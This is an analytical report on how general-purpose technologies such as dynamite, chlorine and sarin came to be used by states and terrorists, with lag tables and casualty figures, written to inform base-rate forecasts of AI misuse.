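# How general-purpose technologies came to be used for harm, and what that history says about AI misuse

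## What is counted: technologies, hostile uses and dates

Many technologies developed for ordinary purposes later became weapons or tools of crime. Miners and railway builders blasted rock with dynamite before others made bombs with it. Textile makers bleached cloth with chlorine for more than a century before an army released it as a gas. Aircraft, radio, biotechnology and cryptography (making messages unreadable to outsiders) have similar histories, and people have begun to misuse generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request. Forecasters who study AI use these histories to judge how soon to expect serious misuse of AI, and by whom.

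Terrorists and criminals are commonly thought to adopt new methods later than national militaries. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that they usually do, though he adds that they have shown great ingenuity. If he is right, a government's use of a technology gives early warning of its use by terrorists and criminals, and the important figure is the time between the two. But he mentions the rule only in passing and gives no count to support it. It can be tested by comparing dates, provided one first decides which technologies, acts and dates to count.

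### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how soon, something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down how long the team would need to finish a draft, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book, which took eight years.

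Kahneman calls the closeness of that last figure a fluke. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. For example, someone guessing the height of an unknown woman in New York would start from the average height of women in the city, then guess higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

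Anyone who averaged only the teams in Fox's figures that finished would have forecast eight or nine years and missed the large chance of no book at all. Histories of misuse pose a similar problem, because a technology that nobody has yet used for, say, a massacre may still be used for one. Statisticians call a case censored when the event has not happened yet and we know only a minimum lag. If one of Fox's teams had still been writing in its ninth year, he could have said only that it would need more than eight years.

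Some models of AI risk already start from base rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) begins with a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, and estimates from historical frequencies and case studies how often each event occurs there. A specialist in AI and cybersecurity reviews each model. The paper treats the uplift from AI separately, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with the technology than without it. Most of its baseline statistics come from sources covering only the previous two or three years, which it treats as a period before attackers widely used AI.

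Unlike cybercrime, which has plenty of incidents to count, the history of whole technologies has only a handful of cases spread over a century and a half. With so few, changing one date or including one doubtful case can shift the result.

### Which technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term "general-purpose technology" in a paper they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. They meant a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention easier in those sectors. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) uses a similar definition and lists steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors, digital technology and the internet as historical examples.

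Scholars disagree about how strictly to read "general". Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey offer two definitions in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The strict one requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy, as electricity does. The looser one requires only that it be widely used across most of the economy, even if it does a single kind of job. The printing press, the railway and the aeroplane qualify only under the looser definition, which the three economists prefer. Both definitions also require that the technology have no close substitute. This condition excludes the felt-tipped pen, which a sceptical historian had offered as an example of an unimportant "general-purpose" innovation.

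Not all seven cases meet the strict definition. Generative AI does, since one model can draft a contract, write software and translate a manual. Biotechnology does too, though its date is uncertain. Bekar and colleagues call it "emerging" in one passage, but in another they quote their own earlier book, where they judged that it became a true general-purpose technology once researchers could cut and rejoin DNA. The aeroplane meets only the looser definition, as does radio, which does one thing, carrying signals without wires, for many trades.

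This report includes chlorine and cryptography because the broader fields they belong to, chemical engineering and digital technology, are on the National Science Board's list. Dynamite probably meets neither definition, since it did one job for a few industries and older explosives could do much of that job, though less well. It is included because histories of modern terrorism so often begin with it.

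All seven are dual-use, meaning usable for both peaceful and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies the word to AI in two senses, civilian as against military and beneficial as against harmful. A use can be civilian and harmful, like a swindler's telephone call, or military and beneficial, like an army's field hospital. The second, broader sense is the relevant one here because much of the record concerns criminals. A single process can also serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to fix nitrogen from the air as ammonia. According to The Conversation, his work made artificial fertiliser possible and also supplied the nitric acid for Germany's explosives in the First World War.

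The seven are cases that people usually cite when they discuss the misuse of technology. Vermeer (2024) chose in a similar way for *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and explained that he picked them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments and companies had managed them. Two of his four cases reappear here. Nuclear technology does not, because ordinary buyers have never been able to obtain a weapon or a reactor, so most of its dates would be blank. Famous cases may be famous because they went wrong, and a later section tests how far choosing them distorts the result.

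### What counts as a hostile use

A hostile use is the deliberate use of a technology to injure, coerce, rob or deceive people, whether by a state or anyone else. Writers on AI define related terms similarly. For Brundage and colleagues, malicious use includes any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". They acknowledge that "harmful" depends on one's values, which makes misuse a contentious and political idea, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

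That approach does not work for a historical count, because many of the state uses in it are acts of war that one side thought justified and the other thought criminal. The four verbs in the definition describe what people did, regardless of whether it was justified, so an air raid counts whichever side carried it out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, limits misuse to harm that a user intends and the developer does not. This makes sense for a company that sells access to a model, because customers' bad intentions and faults in the model call for different remedies. It fits earlier technologies poorly. Haber knew that chlorine was toxic when he chose it as a weapon in 1915, and the engineers who design bombers intend them to drop bombs. Requiring that the developer not intend the harm would exclude much of what states have done, so this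 count does not use that condition.

The definition excludes accidents because their causes differ from those of attacks. Accidents depend on how much of something is in use and how carefully people handle it, while an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out. The Conversation describes an accidental release of chlorine after which the authorities evacuated more than 5,000 people, some of whom still had health problems over ten years later. This release is excluded because nobody intended it, although it hurt more people than some attacks that are counted. Pollution from chemical works is excluded for the same reason.

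The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same division, treating malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks in separate chapters. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes malicious use as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters, and systemic risks as the broader damage from wide deployment. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, while malfunctions include loss of control over an AI system and systemic risks include effects on the labour market. Only the malicious uses have a counterpart in the seven histories. Even if hostile use tends to arrive slowly, a forecaster could not infer from that how soon AI will fail dangerously or put people out of work.

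### The five dates

For each technology the record consists of five dates, where they exist.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Invention | The first working version, or for a natural substance its identification |
| General availability | The point from which ordinary buyers or users could obtain the technology |
| First hostile use by a state actor | A government or its forces |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | Any other person or group, from a lone individual to an insurgent army |
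| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | A single attack that kills or injures at least a hundred people |

A lag is the number of years between a stated starting date and a stated kind of hostile use. There are two possible starting dates and three kinds of hostile use, so each technology can have six lags. A statement that an invention "took thirty years to become a weapon" could refer to any of them. A lag can be negative if an army has the technology before the public does.

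The threshold of a hundred casualties is a convention. It includes the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, but excludes the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and frightened many more. Some technologies may never have an entry in the last row, because their hostile uses work through persuasion or extortion and cause few casualties.

General availability is the hardest of the five to pin down. In *Power to the People*, reviewed in the Small Wars Journal, the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes open technological revolutions from closed ones, in which social, political or economic forces restrict access. In a closed revolution, a technology may become generally available decades after its invention. Its uses can also change. *New and emerging perspectives for technology assessment* (Gazos, Madeira and colleagues, 2024)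 points out that what a technology makes possible often becomes clear only late in its development. Its example is Tor, an anonymous communication network designed for military personnel. Tor later opened to the public, and people used it to host hidden websites, some of them criminal.

Bekar and colleagues argue that a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge, which rarely has one definite date of arrival. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but its status in between is debatable. Economists who need a date pick one. Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, for example, date the start of the electrical era to 1894 and that of the information technology era to 1971. Bekar and colleagues consider such choices somewhat arbitrary but unavoidable in empirical work.

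Chlorine shows how much the lag before hostile use can depend on the starting date chosen. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it in 1774, and Humphry Davy first recognised it as an element in 1810, according to EBSCO's *Chlorine (CL)*. The later commercial dates below come from the Chlorine Institute's *History*. Each row gives the lag to 1915, when Germany used the gas at Ypres.

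| Starting date | Year | Lag to 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheele identifies chlorine | 1774 | 141 years |
| Claude-Louis Berthollet prepares a chlorine bleach in France | 1785 | 130 years |
| A plant in Maine makes chlorine by electrolysis, the first in the United States to do so for bleach | 1892 | 23 years |
| American firms first sell liquefied chlorine in cylinders | 1909 | 6 years |

The lag for chlorine is about 140 years counted from its identification, or about 25 counted from its electrolytic manufacture in the 1890s. The longer figure includes a century in which chlorine was used in laboratories and for bleaching, but no army could have bought it by the ton. The shorter figure measures the time after industry could supply it in bulk. The six-year figure is only an illustration, because the cylinders were American and the attackers were German.

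The shorter kind of lag is more useful for AI because the systems that worry forecasters are already on sale. About seventy years have passed since the field began in the 1950s, the date Brundage and colleagues give, but only four since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022.

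## Dynamite, 1867 to the 1930s

Dynamite is easier to date than chlorine, because its Swedish inventor, Alfred Nobel, began selling it almost as soon as he had patented it. Until then, miners and builders had relied on gunpowder. Chemists knew of a much stronger explosive, nitroglycerine, but shaking it could set it off, as the writer Steven Johnson explains on 99% Invisible's *The Infernal Machine*. Nobel manufactured it anyway. In 1864 an explosion in his laboratory killed several people, including his brother Emil, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Alfred Nobel*. His German factory blew up twice. California banned the transport of nitroglycerine, so the builders of the transcontinental railroad had to make much of theirs on site, according to Family Tree Magazine's *History Matters*.

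Nobel solved this by mixing the liquid with an absorbent powdered rock to make a paste that workers could carry in sticks and fit into drilled holes. He patented it in several countries in 1866 and 1867. Mines and railways bought it eagerly, and within ten years Nobel was part-owner of 16 explosives factories in 14 countries, according to *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies*. Rivals copied the product. In Law, Avant and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-14* (2021), a set of reviews of Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People*, Boyd Brown cites her figure of as many as 125 varieties. He adds that governments hesitated to restrict something industry valued so highly, even after accidents and attacks.

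An army seems to have been the first to use dynamite against people. Live Science's *Happy Birthday, Dynamite* dates its first use in a bomb to 1870, three years after the patent, during the war between France and the German states. But armies mainly wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and Cronin found that dynamite was too shattering and unstable for that. This was not a problem for someone planting a bomb by hand, and Benda (2025) quotes Cronin's description of dynamite as the first high explosive that was widely accessible, cheap and highly portable. The historian Tim Messer-Kruse says in BackStory's *Segment from Blasts from the Past* that dynamite seemed to the anarchists of the period to be "the great equalizer between the people and formal military forces".

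Cronin maintains that Nobel did not anticipate this kind of violence. Ormsbee, in a review of *Power to the People*, finds that hard to believe of a man who invented a powerful explosive. His doubt is reasonable, given how soon dynamite was used in a war. It was probably harder to foresee that small political groups would make more use of dynamite than armies did.

### The bombing campaigns

In 1867, the year dynamite was patented, Fenians, Irish nationalists who wanted an independent republic, set off an explosion at a London prison while trying to free a prisoner. The blast killed twelve people and injured over a hundred. *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror* makes clear that they used gunpowder. Some accounts nevertheless date the political use of dynamite from 1867, including a 1937 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past that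 counts this explosion.

The People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group that hoped to force constitutional change, ran the first sustained dynamite campaign. It tried and failed to kill Tsar Alexander II in December 1879, then killed him in March 1881 (Bantman, 2019, *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed*). The 1879 attack, on the tsar's train, is a reasonable date for the first political use of dynamite, twelve years after the patent, though historians may have overlooked a smaller, earlier attack.

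In the next campaign, from 1881 to 1885, Fenians based in the United States sent bombers to Britain. They reasoned, according to a passage Kenna quotes in *'One skilled scientist is worth an army'*, that England would let Ireland go if its people were frightened enough. In 1884 they set off bombs in St James's Square and at Scotland Yard, where one damaged the offices of the police branch formed to catch them. In January 1885 they bombed Parliament and the Tower of London on the same day. The House of Commons chamber was empty, and few people were hurt. Other bombs failed. According to The Conversation, Colonel Vivian Majendie, the government's inspector of explosives, examined one made of slabs of dynamite with an American clock attached and found that its trigger had misfired.

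Anarchists took up the method next. In December 1880 the Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero listed dynamite among the means of "permanent revolt", and a congress in London the following year urged revolutionaries to study chemistry. Most of the attacks came a decade later. *No one is safe* identifies France as their centre, where recession had left many young men out of work. A man who called himself Ravachol set off bombs in Paris in 1892, and imitators attacked the Chamber of Deputies and Parisian cafés.

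Anarchist attacks killed fewer people than the alarm about them suggested. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counted at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists between 1880 and 1914, excluding Russia. His later count, which starts in 1878 and includes alleged anarchist attacks, comes to more than 200 killed and over 750 injured. Both totals include casualties from guns and knives, which anarchists used for their most famous killings. They stabbed President Carnot of France and Empress Elisabeth of Austria, and shot King Umberto of Italy and President McKinley.

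Anarchist terrorism began later in Russia but killed far more people. Jensen dates it from the revolution of 1905, when the state briefly lost control of much of the country. Political killers of all kinds murdered some 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907, and one historian he cites attributes at least half of those deaths to anarchists.

In the United States, bombings grew out of labour disputes as well as anarchism. Someone threw a bomb at police in Haymarket Square, Chicago, in 1886, and union men bombed the *Los Angeles Times* building in 1910. In September 1920 a horse-drawn wagon loaded with dynamite blew up on Wall Street. The most likely culprit was an Italian anarchist, Mario Buda. The reported death toll ranges from 30 in Hammes (2020), *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, to 40 in Stiles (2023), *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*. Bantman gives 38 and HSToday 39. Hammes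 also reports over 300 wounded. No terrorist attack in the United States killed more people until the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

By any of these figures, the Wall Street bombing was a mass-casualty attack. It may not have been the first such attack with dynamite, since the earlier *Los Angeles Times* bombing and the fire it started killed 21 people and injured about a hundred more.

| Date | Dynamite | Years after patent |
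|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1867 | 0 |
| General availability | About 1867 | 0 |
| First hostile use by a state actor | 1870, Franco-German war | 3 |
| First hostile use by a non-state actor | 1879, People's Will | 12 |
| First mass-casualty attack by a non-state actor | 1910, Los Angeles, or 1920, Wall Street | 43 or 53 |

The last lag is long partly because an attack of that size did not require dynamite. In 1858, nine years before the patent, the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw bombs at the carriage of Napoleon III in Paris, killing 8 people and wounding 156. Dynamite mainly increased the number of people who could attempt a bombing, because it was on sale and fairly safe to carry.

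### Cronin's count of bombings

Large databases of terrorist attacks begin around 1970, so there was little systematic data on the dynamite years until Cronin collected her own. Over ten years, she and a team of graduate research assistants compiled two databases for her book, one of innovation in political violence and one of innovation by terrorists. Hammes reports that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. According to Ormsbee, the wave of bombings reached 52 countries. In the United States, anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934.

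The American figure of 216 cannot cover every kind of bombing. It averages about three a year nationwide, whereas in 1908 the *New York Times* reported one a month in Chicago alone. *When Dynamite Turned Terrorism Into an Everyday Threat* (Johnson, 2024) mentions a New York official who dealt with about 7,000 bombs in 25 years. Many of those may have been duds or the work of extortionists, whom a count of political attacks would leave out. Still, the gap is wide enough that 216 is better read as a count of known political and labour bombings than as a measure of how often Americans used dynamite on each other.

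Hammes infers from the distances that attacks followed the spread of dynamite production. Stiles gives a slightly different figure, saying most European attacks took place within 200 miles of a factory, and concludes that the attackers used dynamite made and sold fairly near their targets.

Both distances are large. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England and Wales, and by the late 1870s many industrial countries had factories. Manufacturers had reason to build near mines, railways and ports. Bombers went to cities because they wanted crowds, officials and newspapers, and many cities were in the same industrial regions. If nine in ten city-dwellers lived within 150 miles of a factory, about nine in ten urban bombings would fall inside the circles even if the factories had no effect.

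One could compare bombings with stabbings and shootings by the same movements to separate the effect of dynamite supply from that of geography. If the stabbings and shootings clustered just as closely around the factories, cities and industry would explain the pattern. One could also check whether bombings in a district rose after a factory opened there. Neither Hammes nor Stiles reports such a comparison, so the distances are consistent with supply causing attacks but do not establish that it did.

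Cheap explosives made these campaigns possible, but their availability alone cannot explain when and where the attacks happened. The attacks came in bursts, although the supply was steady. Dynamite was on sale for over a decade before the People's Will used it, and British mines kept buying it after the Fenian bombings ended in 1885. Nor did a campaign need local organisers, since the Fenians ran theirs from across an ocean.

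News coverage probably contributed. The telegraph and the steam-powered press carried reports of each attack to millions of readers, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists both, along with dynamite, among the causes of the period's terrorism. Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* also links the birth of modern terrorism to both dynamite and the mass-market newspaper. Hammes describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and these recruits carried out more bombings.

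### Explosives laws and the decline of bombing

Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 was mainly a response to accidents. It required licences for making and storing explosives and gave government inspectors the power to enforce them. Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act on 10 April 1883 to deal with attackers, after a bomb went off at a government office in London. The Act made it a crime to cause an explosion likely to endanger life or property, to make or keep explosives with intent to do so, or to possess them in suspicious circumstances. It also covered accomplices and provided for searches.

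Germany passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in 1884, Austria in 1885, Belgium in 1886 and Switzerland in 1894. From the 1890s at least thirteen countries, including France, Spain and Italy, adopted laws aimed specifically at anarchist violence. Jensen notes that these laws imposed heavy penalties for the misuse of explosives, but they also punished incitement and membership of anarchist groups. Any effect they had could have come as much from restricting speech and association as from restricting dynamite.

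According to Hammes's summary, Cronin argues that regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate. The dates of the laws give this some support. Britain, Germany and Austria all passed laws in the 1880s, and the worst attacks of the 1890s came in France and Spain, which had not done so.

The pattern is less clear in individual countries. Belgium had a law from 1886 but still suffered anarchist bombings in the 1890s. In Britain, the Fenians continued their attacks for nearly two years after the 1883 Act, including some of their best-known ones. If Cronin's total of 1,291 bombings includes the 216 in the United States, about five in six took place elsewhere. Her totals also cover the whole period, so they do not show whether bombings in any country were rising or falling when its law took effect.

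Policing is a rival explanation. To deal with the Fenians, Britain set up the police unit that became the Special Branch, and Jensen credits it with preventing several anarchist bombings in the 1890s. Continental governments exchanged information on suspects, and in 1898 they met in Rome for the first international conference on terrorism. Stiles reports that Cronin also considers police and intelligence cooperation essential to ending the wave in Europe. Jensen agrees that careful intelligence work helped but finds that heavy-handed repression made the violence worse.

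Jensen puts more weight on politics and work. By 1900 Britain had the largest organised labour movement in the world, with more than twice as many union members as Germany and four times as many as France. Émile Pouget, a French anarchist who fled to London in 1894, saw what the unions there had achieved and turned increasingly to union organising. Across Europe, Jensen argues, anarchist terrorism fell sharply where economic conditions improved, governments made reforms and unions absorbed the militants. David Rapoport, a political scientist whom Bantman cites, gives a different reason, that the First World War left people less enthusiastic about assassination.

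American workers had a weaker position. Employers who could not impose their will turned to the courts and state officials to stop union activity, as Teaching American History's *Labor Struggle and Violence in Industrial America* explains in its account of the Los Angeles bombing. A later labour law strengthened the unions, and by the 1960s few Americans associated them with bombs. The United States therefore differed from Britain in both its labour relations and its explosives laws, so comparing the two countries cannot separate their effects. Hammes himself writes that the American bombings continued until the country dealt with their social causes. If reform could end the bombings there without strict controls on dynamite, it may also explain much of the decline in Europe.

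## Poison gas and nerve agents

Anyone with a little money could buy dynamite, but poison gas began as a weapon of large armies. Diplomats tried to ban it before any of those armies had used it. In July 1899, governments meeting at The Hague signed the International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, promising not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread suffocating or harmful gases.

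The wording left large gaps. It did not cover gas released from a cylinder, and an army could argue that a shell that also scattered shrapnel had more than one purpose. The promise applied only in wars between signatories and lapsed once any other country joined the fighting. Britain did not accede until August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907). A second Hague agreement, also from 1907, banned poison and poisoned weapons in general.

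### How dye makers came to make weapons

No country had a poison gas industry in 1914, but Germany had most of what it would need for one. Half a dozen German firms made almost 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, and the largest employed about a thousand chemists on dyes and drugs. Several of the firms' ordinary materials were poisonous. They included chlorine, which towns used to disinfect water, and phosgene, a compound of chlorine and carbon monoxide used to make several dyes. One firm had recently begun selling arsenic compounds to treat syphilis.

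Germany's dye companies did not expect to make weapons, and in August 1914 the leading ones turned down the Prussian War Ministry's request to produce explosives. Then a German ban on dye exports, followed by the British blockade, cut them off from most of their customers, leaving them with idle factories and staff. They wanted something to make. By October, chemists at Bayer and Höchst were testing irritants they thought the Hague rules allowed.

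The French were the first to use gas weapons in the First World War. *Gas Warfare* (2016), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, records that their troops fired tear gas grenades from rifles in August 1914. The Germans fired irritant shells at the British at Neuve-Chapelle in October and at the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915. None of these attacks achieved much.

By then the armies in the west had dug into trenches, and the German commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, wanted something more lethal. Fritz Haber proposed chlorine. Germany was short of shell casings but had plenty of chlorine, and gas drifting from a cylinder was arguably outside the wording of the 1899 declaration. On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened about 6,000 cylinders along a six-kilometre front. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) reports that more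 than 1,000 French and Algerian soldiers died and about 4,000 were hurt, while Der Spiegel's *The Technological Innovations of WWI* gives up to 1,200 dead and 3,000 wounded. The attack opened a hole in the French line, but the Germans had no large force ready to exploit it.

The companies began their first experiments only about six months before the gas attack at Ypres. Britain responded with its own gas attack five months after Ypres, although it made about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany and its army took two months just to find a supplier. At Loos, on 25 September 1915, some of the British gas lingered around the British trenches. It injured more than 2,600 of Britain's own soldiers in three days and killed seven. France had relied on Germany for chlorine before the war and had since lost much of its chemical industry to the German occupation. It began building chlorine plants in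 August 1915, and by the following February its gunners were firing phosgene shells at Verdun.

Chemists had known about phosgene and mustard gas for decades before the First World War. Germany first released phosgene against the British in December 1915 and introduced mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas burned any skin it touched and lingered for days, so a mask alone gave poor protection. The Allies knew what it was but could not quickly make it in quantity. The French took eleven months to use their own, and the British fourteen. For an industrial country, then, production was the main obstacle to using these gases, and even for mustard gas it took little more than a year to overcome.

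Governments also hired chemists on a new scale. By July 1918 the American programme involved more than 1,900 scientists and technicians, and Fitzgerald describes it as the largest government research effort in the country's history up to then. Harold Hartley, a British chemist and general who toured German plants after the armistice, concluded that every chemical factory was now a potential arsenal.

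The usual figures for the First World War are about 1.3 million gas casualties and 90,000 deaths. They appear in Fitzgerald and in *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* (Honeyman, Heslop and colleagues, 2025), a review of recorded chemical attacks since antiquity. The casualty figure is uncertain because 1914-1918-online lists only four countries with dependable data, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and their casualties total 496,000. Most of the remaining 800,000 must therefore come from rough estimates, and historians still dispute the Russian losses especially.

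Even if gas killed 90,000 people, it caused only about one in a hundred of the war's nine to ten million deaths. Most gassed men who reached a doctor survived. British casualty clearing stations admitted about 161,000 of them between July 1917 and November 1918, and 1,859 died. Historians disagree about gas's military value. Ludwig Haber, Fritz Haber's son, judged it a failure because masks blunted its effects. Others reply that men fought badly when they had to wear masks for hours, and that this is why every army was planning to use more gas in 1919.

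### Gas after 1918

Governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use poisonous gases in war. It did little to restrain those who thought they could use gas safely. Honeyman and colleagues describe Spain's use of mustard gas against rebels in Morocco in the 1920s and Italy's use of it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, where it caused an estimated 15,000 casualties. Japan used several gases in China between 1937 and 1945, injuring at least 72,000 people and killing 10,000.

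In each of these wars the victims had little or no gas to retaliate with. The main armies in Europe during the Second World War all held stocks of gas but did not use them on each other, possibly because each side feared retaliation, as Honeyman and colleagues suggest. If so, that fear restrained governments more than the law did.

The worst use of a poisonous chemical in the twentieth century was in extermination camps, where Nazi Germany murdered Jews, Roma and others with Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide that gives off cyanide. It killed far more people there than poison gas did in all of the First World War. The scale of the killing came from the state's power to round people up and imprison them, which a measure of the chemical's toxicity would not capture.

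Nerve agents, which stop the body from controlling its muscles and breathing, also came out of work on pesticides. Chemists at IG Farben, a combine formed by German dye makers, produced sarin in 1938 (the date given in Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?*, 2025). Germany manufactured nerve agents during the war but never used them in battle. Iraq was the first country to use them in war, against Iranian troops in the 1980s, nearly half a century after sarin was first produced. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed several thousand people. A non-state group used a nerve agent only a few years later.

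### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher who preached that a world war was coming and that only his followers would survive it. He and more than twenty followers stood for parliament in February 1990 and lost. Some Japanese analysts date his turn towards mass violence to that defeat.

Aum was unusually rich and well staffed. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report for the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a Japanese government estimate that the group's assets were about $1 billion. Members handed over their savings and homes. The group also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold Asahara's bath water, and extorted money from towns by threatening to settle in them. Most officials and experts the Senate staff interviewed put its worldwide membership at 40,000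 to 60,000, with more members in Russia than in Japan.

Asahara organised the group like a government, with about two dozen ministries and departments. The one for science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and is said to have joined because Aum's laboratories were better than his university's.

Aum began serious chemical work in 1993, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, and made sarin that same year. On 27 June 1994, members released it in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city northwest of Tokyo. Their targets were three judges about to rule on a property dispute in which Aum was the defendant. Seven people died soon afterward, and an eighth died later. About 500 others went to hospital, and some 200 of them stayed at least one night. Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo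 and weapons of mass destruction* lists Matsumoto and the later Tokyo attack as the first lethal uses of nerve agents by a non-state actor.

The police did not stop Aum after Matsumoto, a failure the US National Academies call a serious oversight. In December 1994 its members killed a former follower in Osaka with VX, another nerve agent, and the police there did not recognise the cause of death.

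On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush. Zanders (2016) reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. The National Academies count 3,227 people who went to hospital, and another account gives just under 3,800 injured. The figures probably differ because the sources used different rules for counting people who were frightened or only slightly affected. Tokyo was a mass-casualty attack by any of these counts, as was the group's earlier attack in Matsumoto.

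### Why Aum killed so few people

Together the two sarin attacks killed about twenty people, fewer than the Wall Street bomb of 1920, which killed at least thirty. Much of Aum's billion dollars was land and other property, and most members knew nothing of the weapons, so the group's total wealth overstates what it spent on the attacks. Still, it spent heavily on a sarin factory and got very little from it.

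One reason was that an accident in the summer of 1994 shut down the factory Aum had designed to make sarin by the ton. The group tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers to restart it. Aum's own scientists were clever but mostly young, and few had ever run an industrial plant.

Haste also weakened Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Aum had recruited members of Japan's armed forces, and some of them warned it that the police planned to raid its buildings on 20 March. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that this warning prompted the attack. The sarin that members carried onto the trains was dilute, and their method of releasing it was crude.

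Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied Aum's nuclear and chemical programs as engineering projects, put more of the blame on the group's leaders, citing unchecked fantasy, capricious leadership and limits imposed by the group's ideology. Much evidence supports this. Asahara allegedly ordered 70 tons of sarin, in theory enough to kill everyone on earth. While his chemists were still learning to make it, he also had followers researching nuclear, laser and biological weapons and trying to make 1,000 assault rifles.

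Aum killed about twenty people despite having so much money and so many scientists, which offers some reassurance that most groups would kill fewer. But Aum was badly led, and the next group may not be. The chemistry did not stop Aum, whose members went from serious work to a lethal attack in roughly a year. With purer sarin and more time to prepare, the Tokyo attack might have killed many more.

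Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the group, leans towards the second reading for chemical weapons. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that his study found them more accessible to terrorists than biological weapons. He said that growing bacteria takes practised skill, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

Aum's case is weak evidence that private groups cannot make a nerve agent. It is better evidence that making one is not enough to cause a massacre. No other group has gone this far, so nobody can say how typical Aum's mistakes were.

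### What terrorists have used

*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) counts 353 chemical incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide catalogue of attacks by non-state actors. That is about seven a year over 52 years. The number rose unevenly to a peak of 32 in 2016, then fell to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. The paper's casualty totals conflict with its own table, so only the incident counts are safe to use.

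Incidents did fall after 2016, but the fall may not reflect a change in terrorism generally. Almost half of all the incidents in the Middle East and North Africa occurred in 2016 and 2017, when the Islamic State was losing its territory there, which suggests that fighting in the region produced much of the peak. The paper suggests better intelligence and policing as possible causes of the decline, and says the pandemic probably does not explain it, since the numbers were dropping well before 2020. It also reports a strong downward trend from 2016 to 2021, but 2016 was the highest year on record, and a trend line that starts at a peak will almost always slope downwards.

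*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a different database, which covers non-state actors from 1990 to 2020. Of the database's 565 events involving these four kinds of weapons, 434 involved chemicals. That is about fourteen chemical events a year, twice the rate in the first study, largely because this database also includes plots and threats. It excludes crimes with no ideological motive, such as ordinary poisonings for money or revenge.

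| | Castro-Delgado and colleagues | Tin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1970–2021 | 1990–2020 |
| Chemical events | 353 | 434 |
| Plots and threats | Mostly excluded | Included |
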